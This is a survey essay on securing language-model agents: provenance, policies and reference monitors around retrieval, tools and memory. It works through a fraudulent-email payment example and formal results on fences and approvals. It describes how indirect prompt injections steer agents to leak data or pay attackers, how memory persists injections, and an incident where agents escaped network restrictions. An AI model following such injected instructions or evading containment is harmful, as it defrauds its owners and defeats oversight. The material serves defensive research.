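# Where to Establish Trust in Language-Model Agents: Provenance and Policy Checks on Retrieval, Tools and Memory

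## How language models came to depend on documents, tools and memory

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Training sets a very large collection of numbers in the network, called weights. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, its answers depended on little more than the weights and what the user had typed. Companies now put the same kind of model inside larger systems that search document stores, operate other software and keep notes between sessions. What these systems do also depends on the emails, web pages, tool results and old notes that reach the model, and strangers write much of that text. An owner who wants grounds for trusting such a system can therefore look beyond the weights.

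### Stored knowledge and fetched documents

Parametric knowledge is what a model stores in its weights during training. An engineer cannot simply look up where a fact sits in the weights or which training document it came from, and replacing an outdated fact usually means more training. In *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024) listed five weaknesses of models that rely only on parametric knowledge: they make factual errors, their answers are hard to verify, private or copyrighted text is hard to remove from them, updating them is expensive, and they have to be very large.

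Retrieval-augmented generation means fetching passages from a document store and placing them in the model's input before it answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method under that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and turned each into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts on similar subjects near one another. A second program, the retriever, turned each question into a vector too and picked the handful of passages that matched it best. The model then read the question together with each passage. If x is the question, z a passage and y an answer, the system scored answers roughly as p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), an average over the fetched passages weighted by how well each matches the question. Many later systems drop the averaging and paste the passages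 into the prompt of an existing model. Asai and colleagues describe adding retrieval as a step from y = f(x) to y = f(x, z), which means that whoever writes a fetched passage can influence the answer.

Early measurements found both gains and losses from retrieval. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022) tested models on 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts, with subjects ranging from famous to obscure. Without retrieved text, models did badly on the obscure subjects, and larger models did little better. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with six billion parameters scored about 15% and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. The researchers then gave GPT-3 the best-matching Wikipedia paragraph for each question and sorted all the questions by whether it answered correctly without the paragraph and with it. The figures in brackets show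 how often the paragraph contained the correct answer.

| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| **Right alone** | 24% of questions (83%) | 10% of questions (14%) |
| **Wrong alone** | 17% of questions (88%) | 49% of questions (11%) |

Retrieval raised the overall score from 34% to 41%. It corrected the model's answers to 17% of all questions, about a quarter of those the model had missed, but made its answers wrong on another 10%, nearly three in ten of those it had answered correctly. Much of this depended on whether the retrieved paragraph contained the answer. It usually did when retrieval helped and seldom did when retrieval hurt, so the model was relying on the retrieved text over what it had learned. When Mallen and colleagues retrieved passages only for the less popular subjects, their best system reached 46.5%.

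GPT-3 is long out of date and the questions came from templates, so the exact figures no longer apply, but the trade-off remains. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes an add-on memory that learns from a model with access to retrieved passages. One of the paper's measures of success is still how many of the model's correct answers the add-on turns wrong. It turned 21% fewer wrong than a memory trained to imitate a retriever.

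Besides better accuracy, Asai and colleagues hoped retrieval would let readers check answers against the fetched passages and let operators correct or withdraw knowledge by editing the store. There was good evidence for easy updating from the start. Lewis and colleagues took 82 political offices whose holders had changed between 2016 and 2018 and asked their system who held each one. It got about 70% right with Wikipedia from the matching year, and 12% or 4% with Wikipedia from the wrong year. The researchers did not change the model's weights between runs.

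The case for attribution was weaker. When none of the fetched passages contained the answer, the same system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly on one standard question set, presumably from its parametric knowledge. A passage displayed beside an answer therefore does not prove that the answer came from it, and later experiments on citation faithfulness test this directly. Asai and colleagues acknowledged that models with retrieved text still make unsupported statements and that irrelevant passages can mislead them. Lewis and colleagues counted it as a strength that their store was "human-writable", but this also means a malicious person could write to it, a risk that drew less notice in 2020.

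### Agents, tools and memory

A model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop by a program that carries out the tool calls the model requests. The program sends the model a task and a list of tools, and the model replies with an answer or with a request to use a tool, written in an agreed format. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the program stops it. Methods for this existed by early 2023. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) cites Toolformer, a model that had learned which outside program to call, when and with what arguments, and ReAct, a method that has a model alternate between written reasoning and actions.

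The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open standard for connecting models to tools and data sources. A server offers tools, and a client, the program that runs the model, passes messages between the model and the server. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, a server lists a tool called "get_weather" with a one-line description and a note that it needs a location. The model selects the tool, the client sends the server the tool's name and the argument "New York", and the server returns a line of text with the temperature. The description and the result are both text from the server, and both normally end up in the model's input. The specification calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and use them based on its own reading of the situation. It also says that a human "should" always be able to refuse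 a call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, so a client can comply without asking anyone for approval.

Agents of this kind are now widely used. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released the current version in July, it counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 950 servers in the Claude directory, used by millions of people every day. The new version of the protocol no longer keeps sessions, so a server that has to remember something between calls, such as an open shopping basket, returns an identifier that the model copies into the next request. The identifier doesn't prove that the caller has a right to the basket, so the specification advises servers to check this on each call.

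Persistent memory is text that an agent stores in one session and reads in a later one, and it is sometimes shared between users or agents. Storing it does not change the model's weights. The agent asks to save a note in a file or database, and in a later session the program adds that note, or a selection of notes, to the model's input. Greshake and colleagues describe an early design in which simulated characters kept a running record of observations, retrieved the relevant ones when needed, and drew higher-level "reflections" from them. A reflection may rest on several older notes, so an agent that acts on it can be several steps removed from the original text.

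### A purchasing assistant

Suppose a firm uses an agent as a purchasing assistant. On Monday, the assistant searches the mailbox for messages from suppliers, and the text of those emails enters the model's input through the retrieval interface. An interface is any point where text or actions pass between the model and a document store, a tool, a memory store or another agent. The model picks out a supplier's bank details and saves them through the memory interface. On Friday, in a new session, an invoice for 4,200 euros falls due. The program loads the saved details back through the memory interface, and the model uses the payment interface to request a transfer of that amount to the saved account number.

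One of Monday's emails is fraudulent and gives a false account number for a supplier. By Friday, the model's input no longer includes the email, only a note with the supplier's name and that number, and the task calls for paying that account. With the same weights, the model would have paid the right account if the note had contained the right number.

### Instructions hidden in data

The fraudulent email could contain only a false statement. It could also contain a command, such as one to replace the number on file and leave the change out of the weekly summary. That would be an indirect prompt injection, an instruction planted in content the agent reads, which the model then follows. Greshake and colleagues named the attack and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, where text hidden from visitors on a web page was enough to steer the model. They also foresaw attacks by email, and injections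 that persist after a session ends because the system copies them into memory.

The attack works because a model cannot reliably tell which parts of its input carry authority. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the owner's instructions and the content of a web page or email all get "glued together into a sequence of tokens", the word fragments a model processes. Willison, a programmer, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, naming it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

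Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak data to anyone who can get text into its input. Willison lists well over a dozen products in which researchers found such leaks, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. That fix does not help users who combine tools themselves. In a March post, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) applies this reasoning to its own standard. It says the risk belongs to the session as a whole, so nobody can call an email-search tool safe or dangerous without knowing what else the agent can use.

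The purchasing assistant has all three capabilities. Willison's warning is about stolen data, but the attack with the false account number requires only untrusted content and the power to pay.

### Terms from computer security

Provenance is a record of where a piece of text, a value or an action came from and what it passed through. *Reimagining Retrieval Augmented Language Models for Answering Queries* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed a question-answering system that would return such a record with each answer. In the paper's example, a table of restaurant dishes links every snippet to the review it came from, and the system returns those links with the answer. When an answer comes from the model's own knowledge, tracing its source is much harder because it requires analysing the weights or estimating which training data influenced the answer. For the purchasing assistant, provenance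 would mean storing the account number with a pointer to Monday's email and its sender.

A policy is a rule about which actions and data flows are allowed, set by an authorised person and written so that a program can apply it. For example, the firm might let the assistant pay only into accounts whose numbers someone in the accounts department has confirmed by telephone. A reference monitor is a trusted program outside the model that checks every security-relevant action against the policy before it happens. The idea dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted users with different clearances to share one computer. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, which reproduces an entry in the US government's catalogue of security controls, still sets the original three conditions: the monitor must be impossible to tamper with, impossible to bypass, and small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely.

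The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for a system's security guarantees to hold. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) includes in it the operating system, the sandbox that confines the agent, the policy and the reference monitor. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the main reason for not using a language model as the monitor. The model might refuse forbidden requests 99% of the time, but an attacker who can try many wordings will search for one that falls in the other 1%. Willison raises the same objection to commercial filters that advertise a 95% catch rate.

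Most agents were developed without such a monitor. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) compares agents with operating systems and finds that in about three years agents acquired an operating system's functions but "almost none of its protection mechanisms". In tests on three deployed command-line agents, a resumed session trusted a forged record, much as the purchasing assistant trusts its note on Friday. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server label its tools, for example as read-only or destructive, but the MCP project calls these labels hints. A server can falsely label a tool read-only and use it to delete files, so the project advises developers to rely on deterministic controls, such as sandboxes and network restrictions, for real guarantees.

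*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy captures what people meant. If the firm's rule allows payment to any account number in the assistant's memory, a monitor that enforces the rule perfectly will let the 4,200 euros go to the fraudster.

Before Friday's payment, the firm could examine the model, its inputs or its interfaces. Examining the model means inspecting its weights or the activity inside the network as it runs. The inputs here are the emails and the note that the model has read. At the interfaces, a program might check a label on the account number before releasing the money. What could the firm learn from each of these while the 4,200 euros are still in its account?

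## Theoretical arguments for placing trust outside the model

The purchasing firm would have learned little about the false account number by examining the model, since the model did what its input called for. Several theoretical arguments published in 2026 reach the broader conclusion that even a well-trained model cannot replace a check outside it. One is based on the model's inability to verify where text came from, another on the view that security should not depend on why a model requests an action, and another on how little reviewers can learn about a tool before anyone runs it.

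### Telling instructions from data

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) begins by defining what is needed to keep commands separate from data. A trusted part of the system labels each input as a command or as data, under three conditions. First, the label depends only on the channel the input arrived through, so nobody can forge it by choosing the right words. Second, the system can check the label before it acts, and an attacker's text cannot change the label. Third, nothing labelled as data can trigger an operation reserved for commands. One way to supply these labels is what the paper calls channel-bound provenance, in which each input carries an authenticated tag giving its origin, such as "user instruction" or "retrieved document", and a trusted component outside the model verifies the tag.

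Older systems already work this way. A processor determines whether it can run bytes in memory as a program by checking the permissions set for that region, not by inspecting the bytes. Databases addressed SQL injection by having programs send the command and the user's text separately.

The theorem concerns agents without such tags. It assumes that trusted instructions and untrusted content reach the model as one stream of tokens, and that the system identifies commands using only those tokens and the model's own computation. Under these assumptions, an attacker could write some text that the model would treat as a trusted instruction "with non-zero probability". A second model that screens the stream has the same weakness because it reads the same tokens.

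The proof is a short sketch. A separator that sees only content has to identify commands by what they look like. The attacker controls what the untrusted text looks like, and can imitate role markers or the style of a system prompt until the separator classifies some of it as a command. In the firm's case, a supplier's email could contain a paragraph formatted exactly like the firm's own instructions to the assistant.

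Most of this conclusion is already in the premises. Bhattarai and Vu define separation as labelling that ignores content, so a system that labels by content fails by definition. The proof sketch also claims that a successful forgery always exists, but that requires a further premise, that the separator accepts some strings as commands. A filter that classed every string as data would be useless, but no forgery could fool it. If the separator does accept some strings as commands, and classifies each passage by its words alone, an attacker can copy a passage that it accepts.

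Real models can also use position to recognize the owner's instructions, which usually come first. Bhattarai and Vu respond that position is only a statistical cue, which persuasive text can override. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) offers some support for this. It measured how models internally represent who is speaking, and found that when the role tags around a text conflicted with its writing style, the style had more influence.

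"Non-zero probability" is also a very weak claim. A language model typically gives every possible next token some chance, so even an absurd tool call has a probability above zero with no attacker present. The theorem is equally true of an agent that follows one injected instruction in ten and one that follows one in a trillion. Bhattarai and Vu accept this, and claim only that training cannot provide a deterministic guarantee. They agree that training can lower the rate of successful attacks, and they do not predict that attackers will compromise every deployment.

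Attack success rates have to be measured. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that on a prompt injection benchmark for Claude Opus 4.7, which the company has since superseded, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded, and 5–6% of attacks succeeded when the attacker had 100 adaptive attempts. If attempts were independent and each had a 0.1% chance of success, at least one in 100 would succeed about 9.5% of the time. Adaptive attacks, which testers tailor to a specific defence, have defeated many published model-side defences. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises owners to manage a risk that no product can fully remove.

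### How much the premises carry

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, tie the chance of error to a quantity inside the model. A model turns each token into a vector, and the word "pay" starts out as the same vector whether the owner or a stranger wrote it. Suppose an ideal observer sees one internal vector, equally likely to come from trusted or untrusted text, and has to say which. The lowest error rate the observer can achieve is

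error = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of vectors and 1 if the two distributions do not overlap at all. At a distance of 0.9 the best possible observer is wrong 5% of the time. Only complete separation brings the error to zero.

The starting vectors certainly overlap. Pant and colleagues compared a collection of system prompts with 50,000 user messages and found that between 62% and 82% of the tokens in the prompts, depending on the model family, also occurred in the messages. Deeper in the network, the vectors also reflect context, and the argument assumes that some overlap remains. In a small Llama model, the researchers measured a gap between the two kinds of text that widened in the early layers and narrowed again towards the output. However, they used a different measure of distance, which can't be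 converted into an error rate.

They then argue that no defence inside the network can guarantee that re-encoding a request, for example in base64, will never change whether the model refuses or calls a tool. Training covers a finite number of encodings, and attackers have an unlimited supply. This shows that passing tests does not prove a model is safe. The last step of the proof goes further and concludes that every model has an input on which it fails, which does not follow. In the paper's own experiment, two small models refused all five injected requests.

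A theorem about filters shows even more clearly how much a result can depend on its premises. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a filter that rewrites prompts before the model reads them cannot make every prompt safe under certain assumptions. Each prompt has a danger score and is safe if the score is below a threshold. The theorem assumes that the filter leaves safe prompts unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites, and that the space of prompts has no gap between its safe and unsafe regions. Prompts just under the threshold then pass through unchanged, so some prompt exactly on the threshold must also pass unchanged, and that prompt is not safe. A computer has checked the proof, but real filters may not meet its assumptions. A blocklist that rejects some prompts outright does not, because it can treat two nearly identical prompts in opposite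 ways. The theorem also doesn't cover training, output filters or human review.

Changing the model's design can undermine the single-stream premise. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the vector of every data token by 90 degrees, so that "pay" in an email enters the network as a different vector from "pay" in the owner's instructions. A stranger cannot forge the rotation by choosing words, and the change lowered attack success rates across several model families. However, a program outside the model must still identify which tokens are data, and the model still learns from examples how to treat the rotated tokens, so the rotation does not guarantee that data will never trigger a payment. *ASIDE* suggests combining the rotation with defences outside the model.

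Robustness is still worth improving despite these results. A model that obeys injected instructions half as often halves that risk wherever the agent reads untrusted text, including at interfaces nobody thought to guard. But the improvement has to carry over to the agent's actual work. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a version of it trained to resist injection. Neither sent an email in response to 4,300 ordinary injections. The researchers then asked the models only to summarise messages, some of which falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to reply. The original model sent a reply in 54% of those cases and the trained version in 88%.

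### What the model cannot know

In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) point out a difficulty besides forgery: the harm in an agent's action often does not lie in any text the model writes. A command to delete user 7731 is harmless as a string, but it does harm if the person who gave the agent its task never granted the power to delete accounts. Li and Zhao write auth(a) for the authority an action a uses and A for the authority that person granted, and they call the action over-privileged when auth(a) is not contained in A. They conclude that training the model on inputs and outputs cannot teach it to stay within A, because A is missing from its input.

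The premise is often true, but an owner can make it false by writing the permissions into the prompt. The model then has the information, though nothing forces it to comply. In tests by *AIRGuard* (2026), stating a policy in the prompt cut attack success from 22% to 17%, while enforcing the policy at run time cut attack success to 4%, with some loss of utility. For harm in the text itself, such as defamation or instructions for a crime, Li and Zhao still rely on the model and consider refusal training a sound method.

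### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reaches a similar conclusion without relying on a theorem about language models. An operating system denies a program access to another user's files whether the program is benign, faulty or malicious, and the paper proposes treating the model the same way. A forbidden transfer might result from an attacker's email, a mistake, or misalignment, meaning that training has given the model aims its owner did not intend. The monitor blocks the transfer in each case, and the paper does not count a blocked attempt as a security violation. The firm would not need to work out why the model attempted the payment, as it would if it relied on inspecting the model's weights.

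The paper takes five principles from computer security. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the purchasing assistant.

| Principle | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each component has only the permissions its task needs | The assistant can pay invoices but cannot raise the payment limit |
| Tamper resistance | Attackers cannot alter the trusted computing base | The model cannot edit the list of confirmed accounts |
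| Complete mediation | The monitor checks every request, whatever route it takes | No other tool can reach the bank without a check |
| Secure information flow | Sensitive data does not leak to untrusted places, even indirectly | The assistant can read bank details but cannot email them to strangers |
| Human weak link | The design allows for mistakes by users, administrators and developers | A clerk cannot confirm an account by ringing a number given in the same email |

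The paper uses these principles to explain eleven real attacks. It also notes that with written rules, removing a permission never allows anything the old policy blocked, provided the rules keep their meaning and the monitor works. Retraining a model does not guarantee this, as the Llama test shows.

One objection is that a sufficiently capable model will find a way around any monitor. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents escaped their network restrictions through a shared service for fetching software packages. The paper replies that the service broke the rule of complete mediation, because it could make outside requests for the agents without a check. This explanation fits the facts, but it could be given after any escape, since an escape always means that something failed to enforce the rules. It remains uncertain whether engineers can meet the principles in large systems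 while a capable model probes for gaps. The paper concedes that this is difficult, especially when containment depends on large general-purpose services.

### Authorised actions and mistaken policies

Even a monitor that works perfectly does not prevent the many harms that permitted actions can cause. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish authorisation security, which means preventing actions that the user or the situation does not permit, from overall safety, which means preventing all harmful outcomes. In their proposed design, the model picks an action from a fixed list, an ordinary program allows or denies it, and a trusted component carries it out only if it is allowed. They claim that this is enough for authorisation security, provided that the program is correct and nothing can bypass it. They do not claim that it is enough for overall safety, because someone with permission to send email can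 still send a harmful one. The firm's loss of 4,200 euros is a harm of this kind if its payment rule is too loose.

Security engineers call a program in the assistant's position a confused deputy, meaning that an outsider gets it to use its authority on the outsider's behalf. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that limiting an agent's authority without tracking untrusted influence deals with "only part of the cause". A cap on payments would reduce the firm's loss, but preventing it would take a rule about where account numbers may come from.

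Anthropic describes a case in which a check correctly enforced a flawed policy. Cowork, its agent for office work, confined the model to a virtual machine and let it contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own, which the product needs to run. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a user's file could make the model upload other files to Anthropic's address using an attacker's access key. The network filter allowed the upload because the address was approved, and the files went to the attacker's account. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own credential, so the check now covers the account as well as the destination.

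Writing a good policy is hardest when the task is open-ended, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this among its unsolved problems. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs once, but an agent gets its task in ordinary language, and the task can grow during the work. Ideally, a formal policy would agree with the owner's instructions on every decision in every situation the agent can reach, but nobody can check this directly because the instructions are ambiguous.

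Suppose the firm writes, "Pay our regular suppliers when their invoices fall due." Someone has to decide what makes a supplier regular, and whether a supplier with a new account number still counts as the same one. The firm could have a language model translate the sentence into rules, but the system's security would then depend on that model's translation. The paper presents three parts of this problem as open research: defining the terms a policy uses, making the comparison between words and rules reliable enough to trust, and limiting how far a translation can differ from its source.

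In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) doubt that some of the underlying goals have a formal definition. They argue that no algorithm can define what makes an answer correct or useful in a general-purpose system. For example, an assistant asked about a user's next meeting could reply that it is the one after the current meeting, which is correct but useless.

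Labels that track where data came from also become less useful as they accumulate. When a model combines text from several sources, the only safe assumption today is that its output carries all of their labels. After enough steps, everything carries every label, and the labels no longer help anyone decide what to trust. The usual remedy is endorsement, an authorised exception that lets the system treat a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. A telephone call that confirms the account number would be an example. Bhattarai and Vu accept that writing policies is hard and recommend strict rules with explicit exceptions. They set targets of fewer than 5% wrongly blocked actions and less than a 10% loss in completed tasks, but report no tests against them.

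Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian go further and argue, informally, that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests. In their example, an email asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. If the agent has the same evidence whether the statement is true or false, any policy must treat the two cases alike, and will either pay a fraudster or reject a genuine claim. Blocking all external content prevents the fraud but also blocks real approvals. They also tested two commercial-grade filters on matched pairs of emails, one with a false claim of authority and one without. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

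This argument applies to a monitor as much as to a model. A simple program reading the same email would be no better at telling a true approval from a false one. The monitor has an advantage because its designers can give it evidence from elsewhere, such as a record in the firm's own approval system. It can then tell the two cases apart, so the impossibility no longer holds for that request. If nobody has made the record, the request is delayed and sometimes refused.

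### Reviewing a tool before it runs

Firms could save effort by reviewing a tool only when they install it, but *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on this approach. Its example is a mail skill, an add-on that comes with code and written instructions for the model. The code always emails whatever body text the model supplies. A harmless and a malicious version of the skill have identical code and interfaces, but different instructions. The harmless instructions tell the model to fill in a fixed template, while the malicious ones tell it to copy a password from its input into the message.

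A gate, in the paper's terms, is a procedure that looks at the evidence from a review and either keeps the run-time checks on an outgoing channel or removes them. To define a sound gate, Li and colleagues compare pairs of runs that differ only in a secret, such as the password. If s₀ and s₁ are two possible secrets and O is what leaves through the channel, a sound gate ensures that

d(O with s₀, O with s₁) ≤ δ

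for every pair of secrets and every context an attacker could supply. Here d is the total variation distance again, and δ is the amount of leakage the firm will tolerate.

The theorem assumes that the review gives the same verdict on a safe version of the tool and a leaking one (C1), and that the attacker can produce a situation in which the leaking version leaks more than δ (C2). Because the gate has the same evidence about both versions, it must make the same decision about both. If it removed the checks, the attacker could make the leaking version exceed δ, and the gate would not be sound. A sound gate must therefore keep the checks on both versions, even the safe one.

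The argument depends almost entirely on C1. In the mail example, a review of the code alone satisfies C1 because the two versions share their code. If a reviewer read the instructions and noticed the line about the password, they would have evidence that distinguishes the versions, and the theorem would no longer apply. The line may be hard to notice, because instructions only loosely determine behaviour. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that a skill is only a description and can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text.

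Li and colleagues also prove that removing the checks is sometimes sound. For this to hold, the code must produce the same output whatever the secret is, and the inputs the model chooses for it must not depend on the secret. A library call whose arguments are fixed in the code can meet both requirements, but the mail skill cannot, because the model writes the message from everything in its input.

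C2 depends on the model as well as the tool. If a model never copied passwords into emails, whatever the instructions and context, the malicious version would not leak and the theorem would not require a check. Better models can therefore shrink the set of tools the theorem covers. But to rely on this, a firm would have to know how the model behaves in every context an attacker could create, which a finite set of tests cannot establish.

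A single review is also unreliable because, as Anthropic notes, the operator of a remote tool can change what the tool does after a customer has approved it.

Just before a tool call runs, a program can examine the actual message, the sources the agent has read and the user's original request, and can still stop the call. In the firm's case, the program at the payment interface has the account number on Friday and, if the firm recorded where the number came from, Monday's email, neither of which existed when the firm installed the payment tool. The theorem shows that earlier evidence may be insufficient, but not that this later evidence will be enough. PACE, which checks calls at this point, can recognise a registered secret in several standard encodings but can miss one that the model has paraphrased or translated.

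## Proofs about agents that run under a monitor

Researchers still have to show that a check at the payment interface withstands every attack. Once a reference monitor sits between the model and its tools, they can describe the system mathematically and prove statements that hold however the model behaves. Several papers in 2026 did this with proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a proof.

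The simplest result is that the monitor follows its own policy. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), the monitor allows a tool call only if at least one rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds, no rule forbids it and the evaluation ran without errors. The paper proves that every call the monitor allows satisfies the policy. The agent therefore cannot do anything the policy denies, as long as every consequential call passes through the monitor and the monitor has accurate information about the outside world. The proof does not establish which policy would make the agent secure.

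### Why noninterference is too strict

The classical definition of security for secrets is noninterference, which requires that an observer see the same thing in any two runs of a system that differ only in the secrets. For an agent, the secrets are the user's data, and the observer is an attacker who writes some of the emails or web pages the agent reads and receives any messages the agent sends to the attacker.

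Useful agents often violate noninterference. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes a calendar assistant that answers anyone's meeting request with the user's free times. Noninterference requires the sender to see the same reply whatever the calendar contains, but the assistant's job is to give replies that depend on the calendar. The usual fix, declassification, adds a policy that lists what the system may release, but someone has to write that policy for each task.

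It would also be too strict to call an agent insecure whenever its model obeys an injected instruction. For example, an attacker who emails the calendar assistant the command "send your calendar" learns only what they could have learned by asking for a meeting.

### Comparison with an agent that never obeys

Dongol's framework, PlanTERS, compares the deployed agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both carry out the same plan under the same monitor, but the reference agent's model reads untrusted content only as data and never obeys instructions in it. The deployed agent is secure relative to the reference agent if it leaks nothing that the reference agent doesn't also leak.

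A leak here is a pair of runs in which the attacker does the same thing but sees different results. Write Act(r) for what the attacker sends in a run r and Obs(r) for what the attacker sees. Two runs r₁ and r₂ leak the difference between their secrets if

Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

For every such pair of runs of the deployed agent, relative security requires a pair of reference runs with the same secrets and starting memory that also meets this condition. The attacker's messages in the reference runs can differ from those in the original attack, so a genuine meeting request can replace the injected command, and the calendar assistant meets the requirement.

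The idea of relative security comes from research on processors, which save time by guessing which instructions a program will need and running them early. Attacks such as Spectre used this to read secrets. Under relative security, a program is safe from such attacks if running instructions early leaks nothing that running them in order would not.

PlanTERS assumes that a trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. The plan is a short program that reads sources, calls tools and uses the model for steps such as summarising an email. The proofs assume a worst case in which the attacker chooses which texts the model mistakes for instructions, which tool call each one asks for and when the model obeys. The arguments of an injected call can include anything in the agent's memory.

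### Where the fence goes

In the first example, Alice asks for a summary of an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her the summary. The email contains an instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's website with the account number in the web address, and the model follows it. The summariser is not relatively secure, because the plan never fetches a page and the reference agent would therefore have sent the attacker nothing, whatever the email contained.

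In the fenced summariser, the monitor withdraws the fetch tool as soon as the agent reads the email, a step Dongol calls a fence. The model can still issue a call to fetch the page, but the monitor blocks it and the attacker sees nothing.

Three further agents can send messages until the plan calls a lock, which removes that ability for the rest of the run.

| Agent | Order of steps | What an injected message can reveal |
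|---|---|---|
| Late fence | Read email, read secret, lock | The secret |
| Middle fence | Read email, lock, read secret | Private data already in memory |
| Early fence | Lock, then read email | Nothing |

The middle fence can fail to protect data already in memory from an earlier session. The agent locks before it reads the new secret, but the model can send the older data between reading the email and reaching the lock.

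For agents that have to send messages after reading an email, relative security allows some secrets to be disclosed but not others. Suppose the calendar assistant also holds a private reset code from another task. An email that makes it send the calendar causes no violation, because a genuine request would have produced the same disclosure. An email that makes it also send the reset code causes a violation, because no email makes the reference agent send that code.

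### The fence theorem

The fence theorem extends the result for the fenced summariser to every plan. The monitor removes a fixed set of tools, R, when the agent first reads untrusted content. The agent is then relatively secure under these conditions:

- R contains every tool that an injected instruction can call.
- No trusted input, such as a message from the user, gives back a tool in R.
- Each injected instruction produces one tool call, not a longer program.
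- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so it cannot use a secret or the monitor's answers to decide when to obey.
- The run ends. If it does not, the model must not be able to go on obeying injected instructions forever.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing or the monitor's refusals.

The proof compares the two agents step by step. When the deployed model makes an injected call, the monitor refuses it without any visible effect and the reference agent waits. At every other step both agents do the same thing, so the attacker receives the same messages from each.

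The last condition also restricts the analysis to comparing runs in which the attacker receives the same number of messages between one read and the next, so it can miss a secret that affects only the number of messages. This does little harm for a fence, because no injected message gets out. It matters more for a monitor that lets some injected calls through, such as one with a list of permitted web addresses. An injection could make the agent fetch a permitted page if a secret is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise, and whoever runs the permitted site would learn the secret from whether a request arrived.

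An agent that handles emails all day eventually needs its tools back. If the user's next message restores them while the previous email is still in the model's input, the model can use them to follow instructions in that email. Dongol's solution restores tools only at the start of a new session, when the input is empty.

Persistent memory undermines the fence. In the SpAIware attack, a document planted an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory, and ChatGPT loaded it into every later conversation. Dongol modelled the attack and found that the fence fails if loading memory counts as part of starting a new session, but holds if it counts as reading untrusted content. When the purchasing assistant loads Monday's note on Friday, a fence that treats the note as untrusted would remove the payment tool, and the assistant could not pay any supplier.

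### Approving a tool or an exact call

Approval lets an agent use a tool after untrusted content has arrived. In Dongol's example, the agent reads an email, Alice approves a reply, and the agent sends the reply. The agent also holds private data, but the plan does not include sending it.

Suppose first that Alice's approval covers the tool, so it permits the next message whatever that message contains. The email tells the model to send the private data, and the model does so after Alice approves but before the plan sends her reply. The monitor lets the private data through, then blocks Alice's reply because the injected message has used up her approval.

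If she approves the exact call, the monitor permits a single message, with the recipient and wording she saw, and no others. The model can still try to send the private data, but the monitor blocks it unless the data happens to be identical to the reply she approved. Every approved reply is eventually sent and nothing else is, provided the injected instructions are only to send messages and the model does not follow them forever.

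The one small exception arises when the private data is identical to the reply, because the injected message then goes out one step earlier than the planned one would have. An attacker who can time messages precisely could learn from this whether the data and the reply match. Approving exact calls is therefore secure against an attacker who sees only the content and order of messages, but not against one who also sees when each step happens.

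### The Friday payment

If a clerk at the firm approves the use of the payment tool on Friday, an injected instruction could make the agent use up that approval on a transfer of any amount to any account. The monitor would then refuse the payment for the real invoice. If the clerk instead approves a payment of 4,200 euros to a particular account number, the monitor refuses any transfer with a different amount or account number.

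But the number on the clerk's screen comes from Monday's fraudulent email. If the clerk approves it, the monitor will allow exactly that payment. PlanTERS assumes that an attacker cannot write to the sources of trusted inputs, and the clerk's approval does not make a number from that email meet the assumption. Approving the exact call protects the firm only if the clerk compares the number with a record that the fraudster could not change.

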